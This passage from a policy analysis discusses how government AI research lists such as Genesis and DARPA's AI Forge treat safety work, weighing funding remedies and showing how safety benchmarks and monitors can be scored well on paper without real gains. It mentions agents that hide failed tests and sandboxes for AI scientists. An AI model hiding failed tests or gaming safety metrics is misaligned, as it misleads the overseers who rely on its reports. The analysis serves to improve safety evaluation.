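Computing time is a more immediate concern, because two projects can't use the same chip at once. In Britain, a safety team that relied on the public AI computers might have to wait while a mission project used most of them. In the United States, DARPA plans to give AI Forge teams access to computing and models on the scale that leading companies use. Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that a new NSF center will also help researchers get computing power for AI. Public computing centers could settle whether safety teams gain or lose computing time by publishing the hours they give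 to safety projects before and after a list appears.

### Political attention

CAISI's troubles are the best evidence that AI safety has lost political support in Washington. A new director lost the job within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, ABC News reported. Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften the center's findings to suit technology companies. Others think the arrangement might bring the center more prominence and money.

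Genesis may have played a small part. NIST joined Genesis in August (NIST, 2026), so its head, who is also CAISI's acting director, has to divide time between Genesis and the center. But the center's leadership problems began in April, and President Trump's hands-off approach to AI regulation is a much simpler explanation.

In June, the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

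Official lists could matter more in future. Kovac reported that the administration has proposed a rule that would let political appointees, rather than scientific reviewers, choose which research proposals get federal money. A safety researcher whose topic was missing from the government's priorities could then be denied funding despite excellent reviews.

### When dangerous uses create demand for safety

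Challenge lists could also lead to more safety research. People who plan to use AI in a power grid or a weapons plant need to know when it will fail, so they have a reason to pay for better tests.

The AI Action Plan is good evidence that high-stakes uses create demand for interpretability research. The plan called for this research partly because unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake", as Breaking Defense reported. However, the demand came mainly from defense, and the plan appeared four months before the Genesis order.

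Science may now be adding to the demand. One of the 15 AI Forge challenges is to evaluate AI systems for scientific discovery, even when the systems know more than human experts. DARPA wants packages of evidence that identify errors in AI-generated science and combine uncertain judgments from people and machines. It attributes the challenges to the Action Plan and a January 2026 workshop with companies and agencies, so any influence from Genesis is speculation.

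Chemistry provides a smaller example. In October, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark that helps agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The benchmark would help a Genesis team whose agent designs molecules, but the Genesis funding rules don't require the team to use it.

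### Whether a separate safety program is enough

One argument for keeping safety research separate from Genesis is that many safety problems, such as agents that hide failed tests, are the same in a battery laboratory as in a bank. Researchers in a separate program also have less reason to play down a fault, since they don't need Genesis to succeed.

Separate programs already include some work on science. Another AI Forge challenge is about sandboxes, which limit what an agent can do. One intended use is to stop an "AI scientist" from causing physical or digital harm. Safeguarded AI's tools could also be used for scientific modeling.

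The argument against separation is that safety researchers may never examine the systems scientists use. The AI Forge challenge on evaluating scientific discovery covers research done on computers, so a team could complete it without testing a robot that mixes chemicals. A university team would also need access to a national laboratory's data, equipment and staff, which neither side is required to arrange. NIST could have linked the two efforts when it joined Genesis, but it is running two of its Genesis projects through its centers for manufacturing and critical infrastructure instead.

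The disagreement is mostly about how well safety research transfers. A method for writing proofs or reading a model's internal workings might transfer quite well, but test scores transfer badly. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed this by comparing benchmarks for AI agents. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B did best at not carrying out harmful tasks. But when judging records of other agents' actions, it recognized only 4% of the harmless ones as harmless, the worst result of the 18. A laboratory that chose it as a safety monitor because of its first score would get constant false alarms.

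A separate program is therefore a sensible place to develop new methods, but someone still has to test each important science system in its own setting. The Department of Energy could connect the two cheaply by offering a few Genesis systems, including a robotic laboratory, as test cases for AI Forge teams.

### Three ways to bring safety into a list

A government could add a safety challenge to its list, require evidence of safety from every project, or reserve a share of the money for safety research.

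| Remedy | Rough cost in the main Genesis call | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety challenge | $14 million, the average for a topic | New methods that many projects need | Other teams may leave safety to the specialists |
| Assurance requirement | About $12,000 per small project, at 2% of a $600,000 award | Known tests of a particular system | Teams may only fill in the forms |
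| Reserved share | $14.7 million, at 5% of the call | Protecting safety money when budgets are tight | Teams may relabel other work as safety |

A safety challenge would give safety specialists a reason to learn about laboratories and power grids. It would be most useful for agents that plan and run experiments.

An assurance requirement would reach every system, including those whose developers have little interest in safety. The Department of Energy could add it to the six-month review. For example, a grid team would have to stay within a limit on missed violations before it could compete for a larger award. The requirement would work well only if reviewers were willing to reject a fast tool with weak evidence. The Federation of American Scientists proposal *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* would similarly use government purchasing to favor AI systems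 that people can interpret. A company might take that preference more seriously than a condition on a small grant, because it could lose customers.

At 5%, a reserved share would cost about as much as a safety challenge, but it would grow automatically with the budget. If the call doubled, safety would get $29.4 million without another political argument. However, there might be too few good proposals to spend the money on. If reviewers found only $8 million of strong proposals in the first year, the department would have to fund weak ones, count other work as safety, or carry the money over. Allowing the department to carry money over would remove much of the pressure to relabel other work as safety.

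Reserving a fixed share of funding for safety research is the best remedy if challenge lists draw money away from it, but the evidence that they do is weak. The clearer problem is that many science systems may never get a serious safety test. An assurance requirement would address that problem directly, and a safety challenge on research agents would supply the tests that don't exist yet. Together, these two measures seem a better first choice than a fixed share.

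### How a team could meet a safety challenge on paper

A safety challenge would need a way to measure progress, and many existing safety benchmarks do this poorly. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether such benchmarks measure safety or just general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, then checked whether more capable models also ranked higher on the safety benchmarks.

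A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82%.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
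| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

A company could raise its safety score on the first three just by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing." More capable models tended to do worse on the last two, so those are more useful for finding problems that extra capability won't solve.

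A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because users are safer if a better model makes fewer dangerous mistakes. But a government would waste its safety budget by paying for an improvement that was coming anyway. A badly designed test could also have a low correlation, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

The choice of formula can decide what a benchmark measures. A model is well calibrated if its reported confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. Its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model B is right 90% of the time but always reports 100% confidence, so its score is 0.1 × 1² = 0.10. Model B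 gets the better score, although only model A is well calibrated.

Ren and colleagues found this problem in real language models. The Brier score had a 96% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had only a 20% correlation. A Genesis challenge on uncertainty should therefore use calibration error, with a separate minimum for accuracy. Otherwise a team could win by making its model more accurate without reducing its overconfidence.

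Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

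A test can also reward a system that makes no judgment. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues studied, has a model label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" would stop every experiment if it were used as a laboratory monitor. Its F1 is 2π ÷ (1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

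Many safety tests also don't resemble the conditions in which scientists would use an agent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the benchmarks it reviewed use single, isolated exchanges with a model. A research agent might take hundreds of steps and could hide an error on one of the last.

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. A funding agency could go further by having each team test the same underlying model with and without its safeguard. If a laboratory agent misses 40 of 1,000 dangerous instructions without the safeguard and 10 with it, and doesn't reject more of the safe ones, the safeguard probably caused the improvement. If the team also switched to a newer model, nobody could tell how much of the improvement was due to the safety research.
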